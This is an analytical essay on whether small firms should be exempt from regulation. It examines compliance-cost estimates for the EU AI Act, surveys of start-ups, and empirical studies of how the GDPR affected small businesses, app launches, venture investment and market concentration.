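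Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, an insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one, since it no longer risks its own money. For AI, the effect would depend on whether insurers can judge a firm's testing.

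Governments can also require a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that both kinds of requirement can shut out people with few assets who should be allowed to take part. A start-up might be able to afford expected damage of €50,000 a year without having €5 million in the bank. Such requirements could therefore entrench large firms in AI too.

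The remaining option is to regulate safety directly by requiring the firm to run the test before it sells the product. This is a standard economic argument for safety rules, and Kaplow finds it ironic that lawmakers often exempt the firms it fits best. Inability to pay also gives these firms an unfair cost advantage over competitors that would have to compensate their victims in full. A low maximum fine for small firms, like the one in the EU's AI Act, weakens their incentives further.

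Headcount is also a poor guide to whether a firm can pay for the harm it causes. The independent laboratory with 60 employees and €1 billion in the bank could pay for most accidents, while a company with 400 staff and heavy debts might not. Large firms can also be judgment-proof if the possible harm is big enough. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions in losses.

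### Staying below the line

Suppose that duties costing €200,000 a year begin at 50 employees and that each new employee adds €25,000 in profit. A firm with 49 employees has to hire more than eight people to increase its profit. A firm with work for only five more earns more by staying at 49. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, included such rules in a model of firm size and applied it to France, where some labour laws start to apply at 50 employees.

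Firms can also avoid the duties by splitting. An 80-person company could become two companies of 40 if running them separately costs less than €200,000. The EU's rules on linked enterprises are meant to prevent this, but Colorado's 2024 exemption had no such rule. Lawmakers can also replace one large step with several small ones, though this creates more thresholds to enforce. If the duties came in four steps costing €50,000 each, a firm would need more than two new employees to justify each step, instead of more than eight at once.

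Kaplow shows that it can be good when a firm shrinks to escape a rule. In his model, regulation reduces the harm from each unit of output but doesn't eliminate it, so a firm that produces less may cause less total harm even after it becomes exempt. For instance, a regulated provider might handle one million decisions a year, each causing €0.20 in harm, for a total of €200,000. Without regulation, each decision would cause €0.50 in harm. If the provider shrinks to 300,000 decisions to become exempt, total harm falls to €150,000, but if it shrinks only to 500,000, total harm rises to €250,000.

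His other surprising result is that high compliance costs don't necessarily justify a generous exemption. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify gives up as much profit as it saves in compliance costs, so the only net effect is the change in harm. An exemption also attracts firms that couldn't survive under regulation. The weakest of them barely break even, so they add almost no value while still causing harm. If unregulated harm is large enough, it is best to have no exemption, however high compliance costs are.

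This contradicts Bradford's conclusion that some exemption is nearly always efficient before administrative costs. The conclusions differ because Bradford compares costs and benefits for a transaction of a given size, whereas Kaplow lets firms enter and change their output in response to the exemption. Kaplow's approach seems more realistic for software, where a new firm can enter quickly. But he assumes a fixed market price, so his model leaves out the higher prices that might follow if small competitors disappeared.

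Kaplow's argument for letting firms shrink depends on a threshold that limits output. A headcount threshold doesn't limit an AI company's output, because the company can use contractors or automation to stay at 49 employees while it adds millions of users. The public then gets neither the protection of the safety duties nor a reduction in harmful output.

### What AI changes

Bradford advises measuring a firm's size by whatever the rule's benefits grow with, such as the amount of pollution for an environmental law. An easier measure will do if it is closely correlated with the right one. By that test, staff numbers are a reasonable measure for small deployers such as the dental practice, but a bad one for AI providers.

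Harm may also grow faster than the number of users. If fifty employers each have their own biased recruiter, an applicant rejected by one can still try the others, but if all fifty use the same faulty product, it might reject that applicant every time. In that case, the benefit of stricter duties per applicant rises with the provider's market share, which is a reason to impose them on widely used products.

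The fixed cost could change too. If AI tools cut the cost of documentation and testing by three quarters, F would fall to €50,000, and the break-even point in the hiring example would fall from 500,000 applicants to 125,000. Many exemptions that pass the test at today's costs would then fail it. Uniform duties would also become less of a barrier to entry.

Small firms that deploy AI rarely build their own systems, so the supplier has most of the knowledge needed to test a product. If 1,000 firms each spent €2,000 assessing the same hiring tool, the total would be €2 million. The supplier could do one thorough assessment for €200,000, or €200 per firm. Exempting the firms from this work makes sense as long as somebody further up the supply chain does it. The firms would still have to use the tool properly, because the supplier can't see how each firm uses it.

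Contracts can undo the law's division of duties between firms. A large employer may refuse to buy from an exempt start-up unless the start-up supplies the same documents as a regulated firm, in which case the exemption saves it nothing. A powerful supplier can also shift costs onto small customers by making them promise to pay any claims that arise from its product.

In theory, it matters little which of two firms the law holds responsible if both can pay and can bargain easily, because they will shift the work to whichever can do it for less. This no longer holds when one of them can't pay. A practice with €50,000 in assets can sign a promise to cover €1 million in claims, but it can't keep that promise. If the supplier is no longer liable to the victims, it has much less reason to fix the product, and the practice doesn't know how to fix it.

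One remedy is to let victims claim directly from the supplier, whatever the contract says. Shavell makes a general argument for extending liability to related parties that have money at stake and can control the risk. A large AI supplier often meets both conditions. A small supplier may control the risk but lack the money to pay claims, so its customers would take a bigger risk by relying on it. They might prefer one that can pay, in which case a rule designed to protect small deployers would strengthen the largest providers.

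## Cost estimates and surveys of small firms

The €200,000 compliance cost in the examples above is invented. Most published estimates of the cost of the EU AI Act are based on one 2021 study of a draft of the law, which took its largest figures from a single expert on medical software. Estimates for one product at a small firm still range from about €10,000 to more than €300,000, mainly because they count different things.

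### How the 2021 study priced an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the original proposal for the AI Act. For a supporting study paid for by the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the hours each duty would take and multiplied them by €32, the average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector.

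Their unit of measurement was an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. For one such system, they expected a firm to spend:

- €10,977 on 343 hours of staff time
- €12,800 on a fifth of a full-time employee
- €5,000 on outside security testing
- €500 on extra data or software

The total is €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. In this estimate, a system that costs twice as much counts as two units, so this part of the burden rises with the system's cost and does not weigh more heavily on small firms.

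A firm that already tests and documents its software would spend less. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could cover at most half the cost. They based each industry's discount on how much data it uses, without measuring how much firms tested their software. The IT industry got the full discount, while transport got less than 6% at first. On these assumptions, the average cost per system would fall to €18,629 by 2025.

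Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. The estimate also leaves out most legal fees and the cost of reaching the market late.

Certification by an outside body came to another €23,000 per system, including €18,200 for a notified body charging €300 to €400 an hour. But experts told the researchers that notified bodies rarely if ever test each software product. They usually audit the firm's quality management system and review the documents for each product, which costs much more the first time.

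### The price of a quality system

The figures for quality systems came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that launches one medical device. Of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop, six considered his estimates the most realistic.

| Company with 100 employees | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No quality system yet | €193,000–330,050 | €71,400 |
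| Quality system already in place | €117,750–174,800 | €71,400 |

The yearly cost is €9,000 for an outside audit plus €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system. Renda and colleagues write that this employee is a new expense only for companies building their first quality system, but they include it in the costs for both groups, so the yearly figure in the second row is probably too high.

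To adapt the numbers to smaller firms, they assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and the other half depends on staff numbers:

first-year cost = fixed part + variable part × (staff ÷ 100)

For a firm with 20 employees and no quality system, the formula gives €187,000 to €269,000, compared with €264,000 to €401,000 for one with 100. The smaller firm pays more than three times as much per employee. This fits the fixed-cost argument, but it isn't evidence that small firms face such a disadvantage, because the split between fixed and variable costs is an assumption. The largest fixed item at the low end is the full-time employee, and a firm of 20 might give that job to someone who also does other work.

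Renda and colleagues thought the initial cost might deter new firms from developing high-risk systems but affect established firms less. They expected only a moderate effect on SMEs' survival if the law covered just high-risk systems. Workshop participants proposed that small firms share testing facilities and legal advice. *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), a cost model by the consultancy Intellera, includes a scenario in which the EU's publicly supported Digital Innovation Hubs provide some of that help.

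### The €31 billion dispute

Mueller soon used the study's numbers to reach a much larger estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also predicted that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that it suspected Mueller had multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast for EU investment from 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

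| Systems covered | Discount for existing practice | EU compliance cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | €31.3 billion |
| 10% | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €2.4 billion |

Almost all of the gap comes from the share of systems counted as high-risk. Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor, saying that the sectors named in the proposal make up as much as 35% of the European economy and that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary. But even a 35% share would put the cost at about €11 billion. CEPS also objected that the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not all school software.

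Mueller was right that there was little evidence for the 10% figure. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, and the researchers used the middle of that range.

The main disagreement about costs for a single small firm is over the quality system. Mueller said in a press release that one high-risk product could cost a business with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS thought he had added the highest one-off cost, €330,050, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. If so, €400,000 is the cost for the first year only, and each later year would cost less than a fifth as much. The €400,000 figure is also for a company with 100 employees, while the study's maximum for a firm with 50 is €319,000.

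The Commission told Tech Monitor that a company building a quality system from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", because most already had one under product safety law. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost of building one out of the impact assessment because they thought including it would be misleading. That reasoning fits makers of medical devices or machinery much better than a young company selling hiring software, which may never have needed a formal quality system. Mueller replied that if established companies already had such systems, the rule would favour them over newcomers. This is his strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on the €31 billion estimate.

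Leaving out quality systems could also make the total for the whole economy too low. The study's higher forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025. If one in ten needed a new quality system at €193,000, the extra cost would be about €750 million, slightly more than the €726 million the study gives for all other compliance work that year.

Both sides may also have missed some recurring costs. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost but apply it only to each year's new investment. If providers have to pay it again for systems they sold earlier, the totals are too low.

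### What the Commission expected to save

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act amendments in November 2025, it published its savings estimates in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). It based them on the 2021 figures and a series of rough assumptions.

To estimate how many firms would gain from a simpler quality system, officials started with the 1,566,000 SMEs larger than micro-enterprises. They assumed that 13.5% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. This gives about 7,000 firms.

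For small mid-caps, officials assumed that simpler documentation would cut €8,000 of paperwork per system by a quarter, saving €2,000. They repeated the earlier calculation for 38,000 companies, 41% of them using AI, and estimated that 1,250 firms would save a total of €2.5 million. But 10% of a third of the companies using AI is about 520 firms, which would save about €1 million. Officials seem to have left out the 41%, because 10% of a third of all 38,000 companies is about 1,270.

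The delay to the high-risk rules was supposed to save much more. Officials took the 2021 estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for compliance, plus about €100 million for verification, and asked how much costs would rise if technical standards were not ready. They used a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early compliance:

| Expected rise in costs without standards | Share of respondents |
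|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13% |
| 20–50% | 27% |
| Couldn't say | 40% |

From these answers, officials calculated an average rise of 34%, which would mean €68 million to €204 million a year in avoidable costs. The average is 34% only if the companies that couldn't say count as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57%. The percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The survey had 44 responses, and almost half came from companies with more than 750 employees. It is therefore a weak basis for estimating what small firms would save.

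eeNews Europe reported a headline saving of €225 million a year for SMEs and small mid-caps from simpler documentation. The €2.5 million calculated for small mid-caps explains very little of this. Most of it presumably comes from the simpler quality system, in which case the 7,000 SMEs would save about €32,000 each.

The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as overly simplistic and one-sided. The criticism seems fair for the delay, because officials counted what providers would save but did not estimate the value of the protection that job applicants and borrowers would lose in the meantime.

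The final law also provides less relief than officials had assumed. They expected savings from ending firms' duties to promote AI literacy and to register systems that are exempt from the high-risk class, but lawmakers kept both duties in a lighter form.

### Prices and budgets since 2025

Notified bodies do not appear to have published price lists for AI Act assessments, so most recent figures come from companies that sell software or advice. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, a vendor's blog post, puts the direct cost of self-assessing a hiring tool at €9,500 to €14,500, plus staff time. It also cites an industry statement's figures of €319,000 for the first year, including a quality system, and €150,000 for each later year. The €319,000 figure equals the 2021 study's maximum for a firm with 50 employees, so it may not be a new estimate.

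*Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a post by Wondrasek from the same vendor, complains that estimates range from €50,000 to €500,000 without explaining what they include. The old numbers still appear in political arguments. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) used Mueller's total in the headline *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* more than four years after CEPS disputed it. ACT (2026), a trade association, cites Commission assessments that put the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros per high-risk product, and points out that postponing the rules doesn't reduce it.

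Staff time could matter more than fees. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that applying a single technical standard takes 6 to 12 months. Standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act, although a small firm is unlikely to need all of them.

Governments have added few figures of their own. The *SME Test* (2025) from Ireland's Department of Enterprise repeats the Commission's 2021 conclusion that most SMEs would not be affected and that those with high-risk products would have costs similar to large companies'. Yet on the same form, officials answered "no" when asked whether SMEs would face compliance costs. The department also repeats the Commission's reason for not exempting SMEs, that a small software company can affect millions of people.

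### A hiring-software firm with 20 employees

Suppose the hiring start-up has grown to 20 people and has €2 million in turnover. Its one product cost €170,000 to develop. The firm can assess the product itself, so the totals below use the 2021 unit costs without the outside audits. In the low case, the firm already has a quality system and a security management system, and existing practice covers half of the other work. In the high case, it has none of this in place and pays the highest estimate for each item.

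| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading or building the quality system | €3,228 | €96,060 |
| Training staff to use it | €214 | €320 |
| Security management system | €0 | €18,000 |
| Documents on the quality system and product | €7,920 | €19,920 |
| Data checks, testing, oversight and other duties | €14,638 | €29,277 |
| Full-time employee to maintain the system | €0 | €62,400 |
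| **First year** | **€26,000** | **€225,977** |
| Share of turnover | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| **Each later year** | **€14,638** | **€91,677** |
| Share of turnover | 0.7% | 4.6% |

If the firm's profit before compliance costs were 20% of turnover, first-year compliance would cost about 7% of that profit in the low case and 56% in the high case. The high cost, unlike the low one, might persuade a founder to build a different product. More than three-quarters of the difference between the two cases is the cost of building and staffing a new quality system.

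The high case could be too low. Most of the workshop experts thought the hourly wage was unrealistic, and at twice the wage the full-time employee alone would cost €124,800. Each further €170,000 in development costs would add another €29,277. But some of the documentation may be counted twice, because the study priced it both as a legal duty and as preparation for an assessment. The simplified quality system for independent SMEs might also lower the cost, once the Commission has issued its guidelines.

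A dental practice that buys the finished product would pay almost none of this cost directly, though the start-up may pass part of it on in the price.

### How many start-ups have high-risk products

Every large cost estimate depends on the share of systems that count as high-risk, and studies of start-ups have found much higher shares than the Commission assumed.

| Source | Method | Share classed as high-risk |
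|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Assumption about all AI systems | 5–15% |
| Hub France IA, 2022 | 113 start-ups classified their own systems | 33%, or up to 50% with doubtful cases |
| *EU AI Act Readiness*, 2026 | Screening of 50 companies from public information | 74% |

The highest figure, from *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), is the least representative because the study covers companies in fields such as health, finance, hiring and education, where many of the Act's high-risk uses are. The appliedAI Institute's larger study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified 628 German AI start-ups and also found a high-risk share significantly above the Commission's assumption. Missing details about the products made classification difficult even for human reviewers.

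A high share of high-risk systems among start-ups suggests that the people most worried about entrenchment are right to focus on start-ups. The Commission could still be right about AI systems overall, because start-ups may choose regulated fields more often than other developers do. If a third of the systems were high-risk, the study's total for 2021 to 2025 would be about €8 billion, compared with €2.4 billion at 10%.

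The law has changed since most of these estimates were made. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) criticised the original proposal for defining AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, excluding AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance. This should reduce the number of high-risk products, but it won't help a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

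### Surveys of start-ups and SMEs

The accounting and consulting company EY (2026) published a survey of entrepreneurs in June 2026. In it, 45% named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to getting value from AI, and 53% named data privacy. Neither answer is specific to the AI Act.

Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm that sells help with compliance, reported in April that 78% of the organisations it had assessed had taken no meaningful steps towards complying with the Act. These organisations were its own clients, in industries from banking to transport, and those that are already prepared have less reason to hire it.

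The Commission's 2025 consultation of SMEs is more informative about what troubles small firms. Asked about their difficulties with the AI Act, they gave these answers:

| Difficulty | Share of SMEs |
|---|---|
| Unsure what the Act covers or which rules apply | 30% |
| Access to standards, guidance or other tools | 18% |
| Unsure which authority is responsible | 13% |
| Limited resources | 12% |
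| Bureaucracy or duplicated procedures | 8% |

Far more SMEs named uncertainty than lack of resources. A firm with more money could pay a lawyer to resolve the uncertainty, but the answers still suggest that clear guidance might help many SMEs more than a discount would. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, describes a related problem among people working on high-risk systems, who reported trouble getting the information they need to comply, especially when they build on open-source models.

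Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the oldest and most detailed survey of start-ups, covered 113 AI start-ups in the EU and a small group of venture capital investors. About 65% of the start-ups already knew of the proposed law, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site, and 51% expected it to slow their AI development.

The law firm Burges Salmon reports that about half the start-ups expected compliance to cost €160,000 to €330,000, and 19% expected more. These answers only weakly support the Commission's estimate, because the range is so close to the one in the 2021 study that the start-ups had probably seen the official figures, in the questionnaire or elsewhere.

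About 16% of respondents said they would consider giving up AI development or leaving the EU, although ActuIA puts the share at 12%. Moving abroad would not free a company from the Act if it kept selling in the EU, so some of these respondents may have misunderstood the law.

Investors were more pessimistic. Of the 15 whose answers Burges Salmon describes, nine said they would focus on low-risk systems and two on high-risk ones. Overall, 73% expected European start-ups to become less competitive. If investors act on these views, a start-up could lose its funding before it spends anything on compliance, and no cost model includes that loss. But 15 investors are too few to show what the market will do.

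National AI initiatives and industry groups ran appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey*. On the survey's page, they describe competitiveness, trustworthiness and speed as their shared goals and use the results to argue for changes to the law. Start-ups worried about regulation were probably more likely to take part, though their answers may still be accurate.

As an invented example, suppose a tenth of all AI start-ups answer a survey, and 16% of those are thinking of leaving, compared with 4% of the rest. The true share is then 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.2%, about a third of the survey's figure. A larger sample wouldn't correct the error if the same kinds of firms kept answering.

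Stated plans are also unreliable because respondents face no consequences for not following through. A founder can threaten to leave in the hope of influencing lawmakers, then stay because her customers are in Europe. Others may expect no trouble, then abandon a product when they see the first bill. Surveys are more reliable on what respondents know directly, such as whether they have heard of the law, which parts confuse them and whether they have started to prepare.

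About 18 of the 113 start-ups in the 2022 survey said they might stop or leave. Four years later, the survey's organisers should be able to find out how many did. The high-risk rules don't yet apply, so this would mostly show whether the prospect of regulation had driven them away.

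## What happened to small firms under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied to small and large firms alike since May 2018. It provides evidence of what firms did after a law took effect, whereas surveys of founders only show what they expect. Economists have studied its effects on start-up funding, apps, websites and profits. Most found that small or young businesses suffered more than large ones, at least for a while. It is harder to judge whether this harm was justified, because some of the products that disappeared were the kind the law was meant to discourage.

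### Why the GDPR works as an experiment

Researchers can study the GDPR as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some firms and spares others. The EU enacted the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, so researchers know when to look for a change. They can use firms outside the EU with no European customers as a comparison. The law's duties hardly vary with firm size. A firm with eight employees and one with 80,000 both need a lawful reason to use personal data and must let people see and delete it. Both also face the same maximum fine, the higher of €20 million and 4% of annual revenue.

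Difference-in-differences measures how much Europe changed after May 2018 and subtracts how much the United States changed over the same period. Comparing Europe only with its own past would also capture changes that were happening to the internet anyway, and comparing it with the United States only after that date would also capture differences that already existed.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) gives averages for trackers, the small programs that record what visitors do on a website, in the year before the GDPR took effect and the 20 months after.

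| Average number of trackers per publisher | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers under the GDPR | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Comparison group | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3.9 |

Publishers under the GDPR seem to have ended up with about four fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. Their tracking increased (first row), but it grew faster where the law didn't apply.

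This conclusion depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the law. If the first group would also have added 10.1 trackers, it would have reached 26.7, which means the GDPR cut the number by 15%. If it would have grown by the same percentage as the comparison group, it would have reached 34.7, which means the GDPR cut the number by 34%. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the law. Evidence that they did makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

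Finding unaffected firms is also hard. The GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, and some companies outside its reach changed their behaviour too. If the comparison group reacts to the law in the same way, the method will understate the effect. With investment, the method can overstate it. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the gap widens by two although Europe lost only one deal.

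### Venture investment

The best-known study of start-up funding, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), compares technology deals in the EU with those in the US and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. It reports that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US after the GDPR took effect, with a similar result relative to the rest of the world. Before 2016, there was no noticeable difference in trend between EU and US deal numbers.

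The 26.1% decline in European deals is relative to American deals. If American deals had grown by 20% over the period, European deals would have fallen by only about 11%.

| Type of deal | Decline relative to the US |
|---|---|
| All deals | 26.1% |
| Ventures up to three years old | 30.3% |
| More data-related ventures | About 31% |
| Early-stage deals | 34% |

INFORMS (2021), the association that published the study, provides the breakdown. The youngest ventures did only slightly worse than average, so the figures don't show that the newest firms bore most of the damage. For first funding rounds, which matter most for the entry of new firms, Jia and colleagues give a smaller decline of 17.8%. It was 22.7% for ventures that sell to consumers and 12.4% for those that, like the hiring start-up, sell to businesses.

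Foreign investors pulled back most. Their deals with EU ventures fell by 22.2% relative to the US, compared with 12.1% for deals by investors from the venture's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors may know more about how strictly their national authority will enforce the law, or may have fewer good alternatives. If the first explanation is right, part of the decline came from uncertainty, which should shrink as regulators explain what they want.

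A weakness of the first study is that something else, such as worry about Brexit, might have hurt all European start-ups at about the same time. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, addresses this by adding a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. A general shock to Europe should affect both. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to what the comparisons predict.

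That makes it more likely that the GDPR itself kept some investors away. But the 19.2% covers only one kind of funding round, and European investors may have replaced some of the lost money. American investors also led fewer rounds, which could deprive a start-up of the advice and contacts that a lead investor brings.

Neither study tracks the large companies that would gain from entrenchment. Both show that start-ups had more trouble raising money, which supports one step in the entrenchment argument, but a start-up can lose an investor and still take customers from a big rival. Some of the lost investment may also have gone to other countries. Investors would have had fewer places to take their money if every country had passed a similar law at once. Jia and colleagues describe this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each country has a reason to keep its rules lax even if all would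 be better off with strict ones.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

The largest reported effects are on mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Launches of new apps fell by 47%.

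Janßen and colleagues found new apps through Google's recommendations, often months after launch, so a simple count would have understated the number launched in the latest quarters. To correct for this, they compared only apps they had found within the same number of quarters after launch.

Janßen and colleagues had no usable comparison group for measuring the GDPR's effect on app exits. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. Among apps from six distant countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A strict difference-in-differences calculation would therefore find little or no effect on exit. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the numbers also fit a cause unrelated to Europe.

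One possible explanation for the jump in app exits is that Google was removing apps for its own reasons. It took down more than 700,000 in 2017 for breaking its policies. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's main privacy measures came a year before the GDPR or more than a year after it, and so can't explain a jump in that quarter. Their argument from timing is persuasive for exits.

The evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps is less persuasive, because that number was already falling in late 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the app boom may have been ending. The number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by half, so a change at Google cannot be the only cause, but a worldwide slowdown would have affected both stores.

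The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest that the GDPR very likely had some effect, but they don't confirm that it halved entry. The survey may understate the effect because it missed developers who had already given up.

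The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. The apps that never launched could matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of launches. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually cut consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%. The estimate attributes the whole fall in entry to the GDPR and leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice, so it is better read as an upper limit on the loss than as an overall assessment of the law.

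An unpopular app isn't necessarily made by a small firm. A large company can withdraw a dozen minor apps with little effect on its business, while a two-person studio might depend on one for its income. The study is therefore better evidence about the variety of products than about the survival of small businesses.

### Google's share of the web

Most websites rely on other companies' software to place advertisements or count visitors. The GDPR made each of these suppliers a possible legal problem, and many websites dropped some of them. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU.

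Customers tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, names Facebook and Google as the main beneficiaries.

The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 0.50 when two firms each have half the market, and 0.68 when one has 80% and the other 20%. A 17% increase might take a market from 0.10 to 0.117, which is still far from a monopoly.

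Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied 110,000 websites over 18 months and found much the same pattern. Websites reduced their connections to outside suppliers, even when the GDPR didn't apply to them. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so it gained market share in advertising and in analytics (measuring what visitors do). For example, if Google fell from 40 connections to 38 while its rivals fell from 60 to 48, Google's share would rise from 40% to 44%.

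This is the closest the GDPR research comes to showing entrenchment directly. It seems to have happened because customers chose suppliers they trusted, not because of the suppliers' own compliance costs.

Small websites also seem to have lost more visitors than large ones. In *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), the least popular 40% of sites did far worse than the rest. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also finds the largest losses among sites with little traffic, but warns that the pattern doesn't prove small size was the cause. The two studies address the same question with similar methods and may share data, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

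### Profits and the cost of data

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) used company accounts from around the world to compare firms in industries that had sold a lot to EU consumers before the GDPR with firms in industries that had sold little. On average, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at the more exposed firms. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology firms, while large technology firms had no significant loss.

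That strongly supports the idea that uniform duties burden small firms more, but it doesn't show why. A firm with a 20% profit margin loses 10% of its profit if its sales drop by 2% and its costs stay the same. Either lost customers or a modest compliance bill could therefore explain the whole decline. Lower profits also don't mean that the small firms closed or lost market share.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud computing company. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. The researchers calculate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data.

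This would affect businesses that need a lot of data, including many AI start-ups, more than a dental practice. However, the GDPR requires firms to collect no more data than they need, so some of the 26% drop is what the law intended, and a firm loses very little by deleting ten-year-old customer files it never used.

### How long the effects lasted

The studies disagree on whether the GDPR was a temporary or a permanent shock, partly because many of them stop within two years. The two kinds of shock affect competition very differently.

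| Study and outcome | Early effect | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, venture deals | Largest in the first six months | Partly still there in 2019 |
| Janßen and colleagues, new apps | Launches down by about half | About 60,000 a quarter in 2020, against 200,000 before |
| Johnson and colleagues, website suppliers | Concentration up 17% within a week | Gone by the end of 2018, except in advertising |
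| *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior*, website visits | Concentration highest after three to nine months | Still there after 18 months |
| *Before and after GDPR* (2021), trackers in mobile apps | Not measured | Almost no change between 2017 and 2020 |

The last study reports the clearest finding of no effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, concentration among the companies that track app users rose from 0.112 to 0.115. When the researchers gave popular apps more weight, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067. They compared only two years and had no comparison group, so they could have missed a temporary rise in 2018. But their result counts against the idea that the GDPR permanently concentrated this market in a few very large companies.

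By 2020 the pandemic was also changing how people used apps and websites, and the longer the period a study covers, the more such events it has to separate from the law's effects.

### Other explanations for the losses

Large platforms may have gained because they can get consent more easily, as Campbell and colleagues' model of privacy rules predicts. The evidence for this is mixed. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' consent requests did not cause the rise in concentration among suppliers. Janßen and colleagues cite studies in which customers who consented became more valuable to firms, which made up for those who refused. Platforms could still have an advantage on their own services, where they ask users directly.

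Firms may also have done more than the law required. The best evidence is that some websites outside the GDPR dropped suppliers anyway. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about removing several small apps entirely because the legal situation was uncertain. More than a third of the developers in that survey said that not knowing the details of the law was a problem. Deleting an app that earns €500 a year is cheaper than finding out whether it is legal. Better guidance would have prevented some of these losses without exempting anyone.

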